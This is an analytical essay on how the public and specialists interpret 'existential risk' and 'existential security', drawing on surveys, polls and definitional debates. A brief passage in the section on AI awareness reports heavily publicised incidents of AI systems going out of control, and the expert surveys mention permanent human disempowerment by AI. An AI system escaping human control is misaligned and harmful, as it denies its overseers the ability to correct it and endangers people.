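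In *It's a feeling of complete disconnection*, McKenna-Plumley, Turner and colleagues (2023) asked a mostly English-speaking online sample of 225 people whether they had ever felt "existential loneliness", a feeling of fundamental separation from other people and the world. 110 people chose the answer "I don't know what existential loneliness is", and the other 115, or 51 percent, counted as knowing the term. After reading three definitions, 86 of the 110 said they had felt it.

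Counting everyone who doesn't admit ignorance as knowing a term tends to overstate how many people know it, as the results for "effective altruism" showed. This study partly checked for that by requiring people who said at the outset that they had felt existential loneliness to define it. The 93 definitions that the researchers analysed described a deep, even cosmic, disconnection from everyone and everything. The sample is a bigger problem, because McKenna-Plumley and colleagues recruited it through Twitter, Reddit, a psychology website and groups such as university philosophy societies. The 175 people whose accounts they analysed had an average age of 26. If nearly half of such a sample did not know the term, the proportion who don't know it is probably higher in the general public.

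How far this applies to "existential risk" depends partly on language. *Testing the acceptability and comprehensibility of a questionnaire* (Stripp, Viftrup and colleagues, 2023) explains that the usual Danish translation of "spirituality" is a phrase meaning "existential and spiritual". Danes may therefore hear "existential" in religious contexts more often than English speakers do. The Swedish interviewers chose the word because health professionals already used it.

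The noun that follows "existential" also affects how people understand it. "Loneliness" and "questions" bring to mind a person's inner life, and "the existential" doesn't suggest danger. None of the three studies paired the adjective with "risk". Someone who associates "the existential" with prayer might still think immediately of nuclear war on hearing "existential risk".

### How "existential threat" spread

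English speakers have had many chances to see "existential" paired with "threat", which The Spectator's columnist called the adjective's favourite partner in 2015. According to Dictionary.com's page *existential threat*, the phrase began to spread between the 1960s and the 1980s, perhaps because of nuclear weapons, but its use rose mostly in the 1990s and early 2000s. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, commentators used it when discussing terrorism and the West.

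By 2019, the word "existential" was common in American politics. Bernie Sanders called climate change "an existential crisis" in February, and Biden said in June that President Trump was "literally an existential threat to America". Dictionary.com made "existential" its word of the year.

Dictionary searches for "existential" rose after these remarks. On Dictionary.com, they rose by 179 percent after Sanders spoke and by more than 1,000 percent after Biden did. On the day of Harris's debate, look-ups at Merriam-Webster rose by 8,000 percent. Without a baseline, these percentages don't show how many people searched, and some of them may have understood Harris but wanted to check whether the word was fair. But people seldom look up a word they are sure of, so many listeners were probably unsure what it meant. At Merriam-Webster they would have found the definition "of, relating to, or affirming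 existence", and would still have had to work out whose existence was meant.

### Whether overuse has emptied the phrase

Complaints about the phrase grew as it spread. Foster called it trite, hyperbolic and alarmist. One of his examples was John Bolton, then US national security adviser, who had applied it to the national debt. Funt feared that writers were becoming "the boy who cried 'Existential!'" The World Today's *An exponential existential threat to clarity* (2021) treated "existential" as academic jargon that was infecting normal English.

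Many of the examples, however, support only the complaint that people exaggerate when they use the word, not that it has lost its meaning. Bolton meant that debt could destroy American society, and a critic who finds this absurd has understood him. Foster also objects to General Joseph Dunford, then the top US military officer, who said that Russia could pose an existential threat to the United States. Given Russia's nuclear arsenal, that statement is plausible even when taken literally. *The World Today* quotes a question from an argument against strict pandemic rules in *The Daily Telegraph*, "Is this virus an existential threat to humanity?" The writer expected readers to answer no, which they could do only if they took the words literally.

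Overuse could still weaken the meaning. If speakers keep applying the phrase to things that survive, listeners may start to take it to mean "serious" even when a speaker means "final". Dictionaries offer a little evidence of this change. Dictionary.com's page on "existential threat", which is labelled an informal summary, includes a looser use for a feeling that large forces are attacking something and that somebody must act urgently. The formal definitions of "existential" at Dictionary.com and Merriam-Webster still refer to existence. Maurice Waite, a reader of Battistella's post, suggested that the threat sense was losing its force, because he had just heard someone on BBC radio say that the arts were in "a Darwinian crisis".

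The available word counts give the complaint limited support. DCinbox Insights' *Was It Something The Democrats Said?* searched more than 208,000 official newsletters that members of Congress had emailed since 2010. "Existential threat" was not common, and Republicans and Democrats used it about equally. The phrase may be much more common in speeches and television interviews, which are less sedate than newsletters to constituents. Word counts also cannot show whether readers still take the phrase literally.

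DCinbox Insights was responding to a different objection, that the phrase is too unfamiliar. Third Way's *Was It Something I Said?* (2025), a memo from a centre-left American think tank, lists "existential threat" among the expressions that separate Democrats from ordinary voters. Third Way thinks most people would never say the phrase, which could be true even if Foster is right that they hear it too often, since people can hear a phrase constantly from politicians without adopting it.

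Third Way reports that voters in its focus groups never volunteered the listed expressions except to mock Democrats. But Lanae Erickson, a senior vice-president there, conceded in Campaigns & Elections' *How Democrats Should Think About Language on the Trail* that Third Way had no specific poll or data set on each one. She said she used "existential threat" every day, but not when talking to her mother or to friends back home.

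## What people take existential risk to be

People who would never say "existential threat" can still have views about the end of humanity and about which other disasters are comparable to it. If their views don't match the researchers' definition, they may have misunderstood the term or may hold different values. Most researchers who have surveyed the public on this asked about "extinction" or described a disaster in plain words, without using the term "existential risk". Their results show how people judge the danger and what they expect to cause it, but not what the term conveys to them.

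### Extinction and near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment about the boundary that the technical term "existential risk" is meant to mark. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the 99 percent war or between that war and extinction. He expected most people to choose the first, but he chose the second because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would end humanity's future.

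Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction on about 2,500 people from the British public, the American public and the student body at Oxford. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe that killed 80 percent of people, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent and one that kills 100 percent. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The researchers classed anyone who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

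Most people seem to think extinction is terrible but not uniquely bad. In the British sample, 213 of the 257 people who saw this plain version gave the expected ranking, but only 50 of those 213 (23 percent) found extinction uniquely bad. The figure was 19 percent for the American public and 37 percent for the students. In a separate American sample of 183, 78 percent called extinction bad, and the average rating for how strongly they felt it must be prevented was 6.0 out of 7.

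Counting deaths leads to the same answer, because with 8 billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills only 1.6 billion more. Schubert and colleagues suspected that participants were thinking about the victims and overlooking the future, so they showed other groups different versions. The table gives the share of people with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

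| Version | What changed | British public | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | People become unable to have children, but nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder | A note asks people to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | Unless everyone dies, humanity eventually enjoys a long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

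The zebra version fits the suspicion, since people presumably feel less for each zebra and can pay more attention to the species. The sterilisation version supports it less strongly, because the American result was not clearly different from the result for the plain version.

The version with the reminder is the most useful for telling disagreement from inattention. Participants read that humanity could have a long future if some people survived, but would have none if everybody died. They could have worked this out themselves, yet the British share still more than doubled. Many people who gave the usual answer apparently hadn't thought about the long term, so Schubert and colleagues warn against treating answers given without the reminder as people's considered views. However, a reminder that mentions only one consideration also hints at what the researchers care about, and half of the British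 participants and most of the Americans still gave the usual answer after reading it.

Beliefs about recovery could also explain some of the answers. Let F be the value a person places on humanity's future, expressed as a number of deaths in billions, and let r be the chance they give humanity of recovering after 80 percent of people die. If a failed recovery would lose the whole future, the two differences are

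no catastrophe to 80 percent: 6.4 + (1 − r) × F

80 percent to extinction: 1.6 + r × F

The second difference is greater only if (2r − 1) × F is more than 4.8. Someone who values the future as much as 10 billion lives and gives recovery a 90 percent chance gets 8, and should find extinction uniquely bad. But if r is 50 percent or less, that product is zero or negative, and the first difference is greater no matter how much the person values the future. Such a person could agree with the researchers completely about values but think that a catastrophe on that scale would probably ruin humanity's prospects anyway, in which case Greaves's definition might count it as existential too.

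The plain version did not mention recovery. The reminder described recovery as possible, and the utopia version stated that humanity returned to its original size. Schubert and colleagues attribute the high figures for utopia to the focus on the long term and the quality of the future, but certainty about recovery may have contributed.

The percentages also leave out everyone who did not rank "no catastrophe" best and extinction worst. Counting all of them as not finding extinction uniquely bad would lower the British figures to 19 percent for the plain version, 39 percent for the reminder and 67 percent for utopia, but the pattern would remain. The students' responses are more puzzling, since 34 of the 99 who saw the plain version gave such unexpected rankings. Some may have misread the instructions, and others may have believed that a ruined world with survivors was worse than extinction.

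Schubert and colleagues also gave the task to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who saw the plain version and gave the expected ranking, 24 (86 percent) found extinction uniquely bad. The gap between this group and the public is far too large to be chance, but many in the group had probably met Parfit's argument before, since the researchers recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk.

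The outcomes that participants compared did not include the term "existential risk", so these results are not evidence that people misread it. They do suggest that someone could learn the definition and still wonder why it separates a disaster that kills everyone from one that kills four people in five. Schubert and colleagues note that existential risks include some that humanity would survive, but they did not ask about those, so their results cannot show whether people would put a permanent tyranny or a future confined to Earth in the same class as extinction.

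### What people name as causes of extinction

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name up to three causes of extinction in their own words. A language model sorted the answers into categories, a person checked them, and the researchers weighted the results to match the British population. In 2023, the polling company YouGov had asked people in Britain to pick up to three causes from a list.

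| Cause | Named without prompting, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The top answer depends on how researchers group the replies. Climate change leads the unprompted list partly because researchers counted people who wrote only "war" separately from those who mentioned nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. Combining the two groups puts war first, at 75 percent, ahead of climate change and other environmental problems at 65 percent.

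Most figures should be higher in the unprompted survey, because about 90 percent of its respondents gave three usable causes, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have picked two on average. But the figure for AI was lower. Rethink Priorities suggests that AI may not occur to people until they see it on a list, or that they may think of it but worry about looking silly.

People may name a cause of extinction without expecting it to happen, because even someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible has three spaces to fill. The answers also don't show what people mean by "extinction". One in ten named natural disasters, a category that covered storms, earthquakes and tsunamis. It is hard to see how any of these could kill everyone on Earth, so some people may have taken "extinction" to mean an enormous loss of life, while others may have run out of ideas. The 58 percent who named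 climate change could include both people who expect no survivors and people who imagine a ruined civilisation. Asking "Would anyone be left?" after each answer would help to distinguish these views.

People's estimates of the probability of human extinction can differ greatly between samples, even when the question is the same. In 2018, 395 Americans in an online survey typed in their estimates, and the medians were 1 percent within 50 years, 5 percent within 100 and 20 percent within 500. Some saw the words "go extinct" and others "be wiped out", which made no significant difference. But a year earlier, when two online samples of more than 200 people answered an identically worded question about the next 50 years, the median was 1 percent in one sample and 0.00001 percent in the other.

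A later Rethink Priorities survey of Americans found a median estimate of about 15 percent for the chance of AI alone causing human extinction by 2100, although the most common answer was around 1 percent. The median is three times the 2018 group's estimate for all causes combined over a century. Opinion about AI may have changed between the surveys, but many people probably have no settled number in mind. In the 2018 survey, 49 participants volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction.

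### Measuring awareness of AI as a cause

The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports five surveys with a similar open-ended question. ("Xrisk" is short for "existential risk".) The Observatory, an organisation concerned with public awareness of these risks, asks US adults to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, starting with the most probable. It counts people as aware of AI xrisk if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they only write "technology".

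By this measure, awareness was 7 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, 12 percent in April 2023 and 15 percent in April 2024. It reached 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in the latest wave, in 2026. The earlier figures, like the 9 percent in Britain, are now mainly of historical interest. The Observatory suggests that the recent rise may be due to faster progress in AI and a summer of heavily reported incidents in which AI systems went out of control.

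The Existential Risk Observatory also warns against relying on the exact numbers, because its method is rough, some participants do not take all the questions seriously, and some answers are contradictory. It does not consider the 34 percent figure very meaningful on its own and trusts the direction of the trend more.

Sampling error supports that caution. The Observatory gives a sample size of 300. If each wave was a random sample of that size, the 34 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The rise from 24 to 34 percent would then be a real increase of between 3 and 17 points, while the rise from 12 to 15 percent could be chance. The post's full title adds that "the curve is steepening", which the Observatory treats as more speculative. An increase at the lower end of the 3-to-17-point range would be consistent with no acceleration. The participants were also volunteers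 from an online platform, so "34% of the US public" is too strong a claim for this sample.

Readers of the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the post about the previous wave, raised the more basic objection that someone may know all about the danger from AI and still consider three other causes more likely. Two people who both list AI may also disagree enormously about how likely it is to cause extinction. The Observatory doubted that either point made much difference, since few people have three other serious worries about extinction. That may be true of serious worries, but the British respondents had little trouble filling three spaces, and anyone who listed climate change, nuclear war and pandemics would have no space left for AI.

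Rethink Priorities found a possible example of this crowding. Supporters of Reform, a right-wing British party, tended to be the most likely to mention AI, even though the party's manifesto did not raise concerns about it. They were also much less likely to mention climate change, which may have left room for AI in their answers. The American figure for AI could rise in the same way if people became less worried about something else.

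The Observatory had also asked people for the probability of extinction. Many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk. The Observatory therefore considers the list a fairer measure, although it says both methods usually showed similar trends.

Results differ again when the question mentions AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, in which 27 percent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Both can be true, because people can worry about something they think is unlikely. None of these figures, including the Observatory's 34 percent,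 measures how many people understand "existential risk". Under the Observatory's measure, someone who has never heard the term counts as aware if they write "robots", but an expert who lists pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids does not.

### How specialists read the definition

Specialists, like lay people, disagree about the boundary. In 2021, a researcher sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The first asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical research on AI safety. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20 and 30 percent.

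The researcher chose this wording because he worried that if he wrote only "existential risk", some people would think just of extinction, and others of losing everything humanity could ever achieve in the universe. He said he had equated existential risk with extinction when he first joined the effective altruism community.

The replacement caused confusion too. One respondent wrote that "drastically less" could describe a wonderful future that might have been far better, or the destruction of the world, and answered 20 percent as a compromise between the two readings. A reader of the results could not tell whether the loss was meant to be relative or absolute. If the future could be almost infinitely valuable, losing a thousandth of that value is a tiny relative loss but an immense absolute one.

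The researcher answered that he meant a large relative loss, and he thought losing 10 percent of humanity's potential would qualify. Another participant thought most people would count only a loss of nearly all of it, leaving perhaps 10 percent or less, and quoted Ord's statement that "very little remains" of humanity's potential after an existential catastrophe. The researcher accepted that his threshold was not the standard one but still found it more useful.

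The choice of reading can change an estimate a great deal. Suppose a specialist sees a 5 percent chance that AI destroys more than 90 percent of the future's value, and a further 15 percent chance that it destroys between 10 and 90 percent. With the same beliefs, the specialist would answer 5 percent on the strict reading and 20 percent on the loose one. How much this affected the real survey is unknown. The researcher had left the threshold vague because many of the scenarios he had in mind would destroy nearly all of the future's value, and both readings count those scenarios. One person who noticed the ambiguity said it made no real difference to his quick forecasts.

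A second survey from about the same time used the term "existential catastrophe" and supplied Bostrom's 2013 definition. Its 75 respondents gave a median probability of 10 percent that AI would cause such a catastrophe. This should have been higher than the figures in the first survey, because the question covered more ways for AI to cause harm, including deliberate misuse. One of the organisers suggested that some respondents had taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction despite the definition, since people often skip definitions. The organiser also thought that "drastically less" value simply sounded more likely.

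Those explanations are plausible but unproven, because the surveys differed in other ways. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who gave especially high estimates, made up five of the 27 people who stated an affiliation in the first survey but only one of 43 in the second. The second survey also had people choose from a list of percentages, with 14 options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

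Wording seems to affect answers outside this small circle as well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In that survey, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, with human extinction as the example. Between 41 and 51 percent gave at least that chance when asked more directly about extinction.

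By February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security had surveyed leaders in the field about specific outcomes instead of using abstract language. Before the meeting, they asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent, with estimates ranging from 5 to 95 percent.

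This wording makes clear that the question covers more than extinction, but respondents still disagreed about "disempowerment". One would not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences kept a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that such a future might not be bad. On that view, some of the outcomes in the question might not be existential catastrophes. A third asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

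The phrase also leaves unclear whether a permanent tyranny counts. If a small group used AI to rule forever, nearly everyone would lose power, but some humans would keep it. Elsewhere in the survey, the organisers treated takeover by humans using AI as a separate category, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources devoted to it. A respondent could reasonably have included that danger in the 25 percent or left it out.

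## What people may hear in "existential security"

Specialists disagree about exactly what counts as an "existential risk", but they share the same basic idea. "Existential security" names different ideas in different fields, so someone who learned the phrase in a sociology course could know its sociological meaning and still misunderstand Ord. People who have never studied the term have to guess its meaning from two words whose everyday senses mostly have nothing to do with humanity's future.

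### What scholars mean by it

Ord uses "existential security" for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Sears (2020) uses it in *Existential security* for a kind of policy. He starts from the idea that security always means protecting something from threats to its survival. National security protects the state. Human security, a term that a UN report popularised in 1994, protects individuals from dangers such as hunger, disease and violence. Sears argues that neither is adequate for human-made threats that could destroy civilisation or humanity. National security thinking could even make these threats worse, as when a country builds more nuclear weapons to protect itself. He proposes policy that aims to protect humankind.

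Ord and Sears are both concerned with humanity's survival, but a government could adopt Sears's policy without reducing the risk. Sears also deals only with man-made threats, whereas Ord's total risk includes natural ones such as asteroids. Sears sets the minimum harm at "civilizational collapse" but doesn't say the collapse must be permanent.

The sociological sense is older and much more personal. Norris and Inglehart (2004), in *Sacred and Secular*, define existential security as "the feeling that survival is secure enough that it can be taken for granted". They list schooling, basic healthcare, enough food, clean water and a minimal safety net among the conditions that produce it. They use the concept to explain why religion has weakened in rich countries. They argue that people who grow up with threats to their family or community tend to be more religious than people who grow up in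 safe and predictable conditions, and they test the theory with surveys from almost eighty societies between 1981 and 2001.

A person can have existential security in this sociological sense while humanity lacks it in Ord's sense. For example, a well-paid Canadian who never thinks about nuclear war has it even if a nuclear war is about to start. The reverse is also possible, since a farmer who depends on unreliable rain would lack sociological security even if humanity's long-term survival were almost guaranteed.

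Other scholars bring back the question of life's meaning. In *Zur Theorie des Zusammenhangs von existenzieller Sicherheit und Säkularisierung*, Franzmann objects that Norris and Inglehart's theory is too materialistic. He argues that people need answers about the meaning of their lives as urgently as they need food, and that a crisis of meaning can threaten their existence as much as a famine. In *Educational Security, Existential Security, and Sociology*, Segerstrale writes that existential security involves sustaining the individual as "a physical and mental being". She also includes the person's wider surroundings, which can extend to world politics and the growth of technological power.

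The surveys behind *Sacred and Secular* don't show what the public means by "existential security." Sociology Twynham's *Existential security theory* (2018), a teaching page, reports a criticism by a scholar named Vasquez that Norris and Inglehart relied on income figures and did not examine people's own definitions of the term. Later researchers asked individuals about hardship and worry, but answers about experiences such as going hungry don't show what people would take the phrase to mean.

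### Whether the language of security serves power

Sears drew on securitisation theory, which describes how leaders turn an issue into a matter of security. They declare that something valuable faces an existential threat, which helps them justify measures that people would not accept in normal politics. In *Existential security*, a commentary on Sears's article, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit him with making explicit what others in the field had only assumed, but they worry about applying the logic of securitisation to all of humanity.

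One reason is that somebody has to decide what counts as protecting humanity, and powerful groups have often used violence in humanity's name. Another is that a risk, unlike a direct and looming threat, can be distant and uncertain. If governments may take emergency measures against anything that could one day become a threat, the emergency could last indefinitely. Hobson and Corry point to Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to worldwide surveillance and pre-emptive policing. They also doubt that "security" loses its associations with states and enemies just because scholars apply it to the planet. They fear that existential security will become "the practices of a global security elite".

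Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, gives grounds for a reply. He applies the concept to nuclear weapons, and his conclusions would restrain the most powerful states. He argues that existential security probably requires abolishing nuclear weapons, and that the great powers should replace deterrence with "common security", in which rivals seek safety together instead of against each other. On this view, national security policy is already the greater danger, because it accepts a permanent risk of mutual destruction.

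The reply weakens the claim that existential security must serve those already in power, but it doesn't remove the worry. Lewis-Jones also says that existential security can succeed only if states present it as in their own national interest. That would leave the institutions that Hobson and Corry distrust in charge of the policy. Their objection is weaker against Ord's sense of the term, since a world at low risk could be desirable even if some ways of reaching it were not.

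A listener who associates "existential security" with surveillance may therefore understand the term correctly. They may know that it means lasting safety for humanity but suspect that governments would use it as an excuse to spy on people. Some specialists share this suspicion.

### What "security" means to lay people

For *Vernacular Securities and Their Study*, Jarvis and Lister (2012) held 14 focus groups with a total of 81 people in England and Wales in 2010. They deliberately recruited Black, White and Asian participants from London and Birmingham as well as less metropolitan places such as Oldham and Llanelli. One of the five main questions was "What does security mean to you?" They identified six understandings of security.

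| Understanding | What security involves | A participant's words |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Staying alive and having necessities such as food and housing | "security means like to protect your life" |
| Belonging | Feeling at home in a place and with the people there | "Security means feeling happy where you are" |
| Hospitality | Feeling welcome | "if we feel welcome we'd probably feel more secure" |
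| Equality | Having the same rights and treatment as others | "security is equality, to have all the same rights" |
| Freedom | Living as one wants within the law, without fear | "you can do what you want and be where you want" |
| Insecurity | Intrusion and the loss of rights in the name of security | "I think of martial law" |

Survival sounds closest to what Ord and Sears have in mind, but participants who answered "survival" always meant the survival of individual people. Very few participants in any group described security in terms of the state or its armed forces.

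The last understanding is the only one in which security is undesirable. In Birmingham, one group discussed surveillance cameras that anti-terrorism money had paid for in two mainly Muslim suburbs. One participant thought tight security gave some sense of safety. Another replied, "It's not for our security though, it's for others." Hobson and Corry raise much the same question about who security is for when humanity is to be secured.

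Jarvis and Lister did not choose a representative sample, so their results cannot show how common each understanding is. They also recruited people for a project that covered anti-terrorism policy, which could have made surveillance more prominent, although the groups discussed security before that policy. Another of their main questions was about threats to "your own security", which may have encouraged personal answers. But a separate project had similar results. On a University of Exeter news page, Nick Vaughan-Williams of the University of Warwick says the project's focus groups thought of security mainly as protection from physical threats to themselves and rarely mentioned national threats.

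Surveys suggest that money matters at least as much. In early 2023, 1,091 people in the UK aged 16 to 30 and 2,004 aged 31 to 75 described a secure life in their own words. Rethinking Security's *How does the UK public define its own security* (2024) reports that half of each age group mentioned financial security, mostly meaning enough money for basics such as food and housing. Only 4 percent mentioned crime, and almost nobody mentioned war or terrorism. The survey took place during a cost-of-living crisis, and its result suited Rethinking Security, which was preparing a "human security strategy" for the UK.

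When the same people rated 28 issues as threats to national security, their answers were different. They rated corruption highest and the actions of the UK government second, and also gave pandemics and climate change high ratings. People who think of rent when they consider their own security can evidently think on a larger scale when asked about the country's.

The word before "security" can change the scale in the same way. Hopner, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Security Psychology*, surveyed 2,162 Australians and New Zealanders online in September 2021, asking them to write down the first things that came to mind for ten kinds of security and what each kind meant to them. The list included personal, health, food, cyber, community, economic, national, environmental, political and global security, but not existential security.

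People associated "economic security" with jobs and stable incomes, and "cyber security" with passwords and identity theft. They took "personal security" to include emotional and mental safety as well as protection from burglars. They associated "national security" with borders, terrorism and the armed forces. The military meaning, so rare in the British focus groups, came up readily when the adjective suggested it.

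People understood "environmental security" in two ways. Many wrote about protecting the planet, sometimes for future generations, while others wrote about protection from natural dangers such as bush fires, earthquakes and floods. The mentions of future generations suggest that lay people can connect security with the distant future, although it may not be their first thought.

Participants also ranked the ten kinds of security by how important each was to them. Personal security came first in both countries. Global security came ninth in Australia and last in New Zealand, even though only 34 percent of Australians and 29 percent of New Zealanders felt they had it.

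Hopner and colleagues summarise the meanings and quote examples, but do not count how often each meaning came up, so their study cannot show which were most common. The survey also took place during COVID-19 lockdowns, which probably affected what people thought of. Some participants may also have looked up the terms, as in the research on "effective altruism". One New Zealander's definition of food security is almost word for word the one used by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

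### Likely misreadings

No published study seems to have examined what lay people think "existential security" means. Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* (EA is effective altruism) comes closest, but it measured how much people liked the phrase, not what they thought it meant.

The readings in the table are therefore predictions. They come from combining everyday senses of "existential" with what lay people say about "security".

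| Predicted reading | What "existential" might contribute | What "security" might contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Peace of mind or a sense of purpose | "Existential crisis" | Belonging, emotional safety |
| A secure livelihood | The means of existence | Income, work and housing |
| Personal safety | A person's own existence | Protection of one's life |
| National defence | "Existential threat" to a country | Borders and armed forces |
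| Surveillance or emergency powers | "Existential threat" as a reason for drastic action | Cameras, martial law |

People who see the phrase "existential security" on its own are probably most likely to misread it as peace of mind. The Danish and Swedish research linked "existential" with faith, purpose and a person's own life, and the British focus groups linked "security" with feeling at home. In a speech about war, people seem more likely to take the phrase to mean national defence, because politicians often say that countries face existential threats.

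The prediction about livelihoods is weaker than the British survey suggests, because English speakers rarely use "existential" to describe wages or rent. German speakers might be more likely to make this connection, since *Existenz* can also mean a person's livelihood.

Context should rule out many of these readings. Few people who heard the phrase in a speech about engineered viruses would think it meant a steady job. But the same speech might make listeners more likely to think of surveillance, because they could wonder how a government would stop anyone from making such a virus.

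Researchers could test this by showing one group the phrase alone and another the phrase in a sentence about threats to humanity, then asking both groups what the phrase means. If personal readings were common in the first group but rare in the second, speakers could avoid most of them by giving context. If they were still common in the second group, the case for a different name would be stronger.

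People who correctly guess that the phrase is about humanity could still misunderstand "security". People call themselves financially secure if they can pay their bills now and for the next few years. They might similarly think that a few decades without a nuclear war would amount to existential security, although Ord requires the risk to stay low throughout the future. They might also equate security with survival, and so think that a permanent worldwide police state would provide existential security if it prevented every war and engineered pandemic. Ord could count that regime as an existential catastrophe.

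## How existential risk, existential security and other names compare

"Existential risk" and "existential security" are two of several names used for much the same work. Organisations also describe it as reducing extinction risk or global catastrophic risk, as longtermism, or as AI safety, and the people who do it have argued about these names since at least 2017. Most of their arguments are guesses about how outsiders will react, but in 2024 Rethink Priorities tested how much the public liked several of the names.

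### Whether "existential risk" makes people look it up

A report on the 2017 survey of effective altruists used "far future" for one group of causes, and readers argued about the name in the comments around September 2017. One preferred "long-term future", because "far future" made the idea sound stranger than it was and seemed to ignore everything in between. Another thought "existential risks" would be clearer and more honest, since medical advances and policy changes also affect the long-term future.

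One person objected to that suggestion, saying that "existential risk" has "no obvious meaning unless you've studied what it means" and could sound related to existentialism. They added that even people who knew the term often used it to mean only extinction.

A participant called Rob defended the term "existential risk" because it sounds technical, which he thought made people who didn't know it more likely to look it up. He said people assume they already understand "long-term future", and that searching for that phrase turns up no consistent definition. He conceded that sounding technical doesn't help with people who wrongly think they know what "existential risk" means.

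Nobody seems to have measured how many people look the term up after hearing it. Dictionary searches for "existential" jumped when politicians used the word, which gives Rob some support, but those people looked up only the adjective. His concession may also apply to many people. In the American climate interviews, the participants who took "adaptation" to mean a film version of a book expressed no uncertainty. Someone equally sure that an existential risk is a crisis of purpose has no reason to look it up.

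People often use "existential risk" to mean only extinction. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recommends saying "extinction" when that is the intended meaning. That word is plainer, but it doesn't cover a permanent tyranny. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that "catastrophe" could mislead ordinary listeners as much as "existential" does. If a contented future confined to Earth counts as an existential catastrophe, the people living in it might not notice anything wrong.

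### Whether the name should carry a moral view

The best-known argument against "longtermism" as a public name is Scott Alexander's blog post *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (April 2022). Alexander pointed out that AI, pandemics and nuclear war could all kill enormous numbers of people within a few decades, so people can care about these dangers without caring about anyone in the year 30,000. The name "existential risk" leads sceptics to question whether the danger is real, which Alexander thought was the right thing to argue about, while "long-termism" leads them to a contested question in moral philosophy.

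He accepted that the two outlooks can give different advice and made up a case to show it. One project will certainly lift a billion people out of poverty, and another has a 1 percent chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people alive. Suppose poverty is a tenth as bad as death. For someone who counts only people alive today, the projects are equally good:

1 billion × 0.1 = 100 million

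10 billion × 0.01 = 100 million

Someone who also counts all the generations that the war would prevent from being born should strongly prefer the second project. But Alexander could make the sums equal only by assuming that the first project was certain to succeed, and he doubted that such choices arise often in practice.

Other writers have made similar arguments. *Why say ‘longtermism’ and not just ‘extinction risk’?*, from August 2022, argues that reducing extinction risk is only one part of longtermism, so the narrower case should convince more people. Its example is an interview about longtermism in which the economist Tyler Cowen asked MacAskill whether adding up consequences still makes sense for extremely large populations, a problem that a defence of preventing extinction would not have raised. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* argues that curbing existential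 risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas". By August 2023, according to *Longtermist causes is a tricky classification*, many people working on "longtermist" causes had no strong interest in the long-term future, so the label no longer described them.

MacAskill replied to Alexander later in 2022, as his book *What We Owe the Future* was coming out. He wanted to promote both terms but preferred "longtermism", because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed. People recruited to support a means to a goal can stop serving the goal itself. If campaigners ask people to eat less meat for their health, some may replace beef with chicken, which could increase the number of animals on farms. Likewise, people who join out of fear of AI may lose interest if progress slows, or support faster development if they decide the technology is likely to go well.

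This is a good reason to explain longtermism to people who might devote their careers to it, but a weaker reason to use the word for the danger itself, since a speaker can call the danger "existential risk" and describe the moral view separately.

Another participant pointed out that people who worry about their own lifetimes want the risk to fall as far as possible now, while longtermists need it to stay low, because otherwise the long future they hope for will probably never happen. "Existential security" refers to this lasting low risk, but Alexander's appeal to "you and everyone you know" gives a listener no particular reason to want it.

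The same appeal also fits "existential risk" less well than he suggested. To a listener thinking about their own survival, a war that kills 99 percent of people is almost as frightening as one that kills everybody. In a later debate, one critic called the appeal very misleading when it comes from people who seriously consider only disasters that leave almost no survivors. If the reason to act is that the listener might die, "global catastrophic risk" describes the danger better.

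### Whether "global catastrophic risk" says too little

By 2023, some organisations had moved towards that name. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on these dangers, had replaced "longtermism" in one team's name with "GCR", short for "global catastrophic risk". That November, Tom Barnes guessed in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* (2023) that such changes were mostly about publicity. He expected them to attract more people and money, but thought they had drawbacks.

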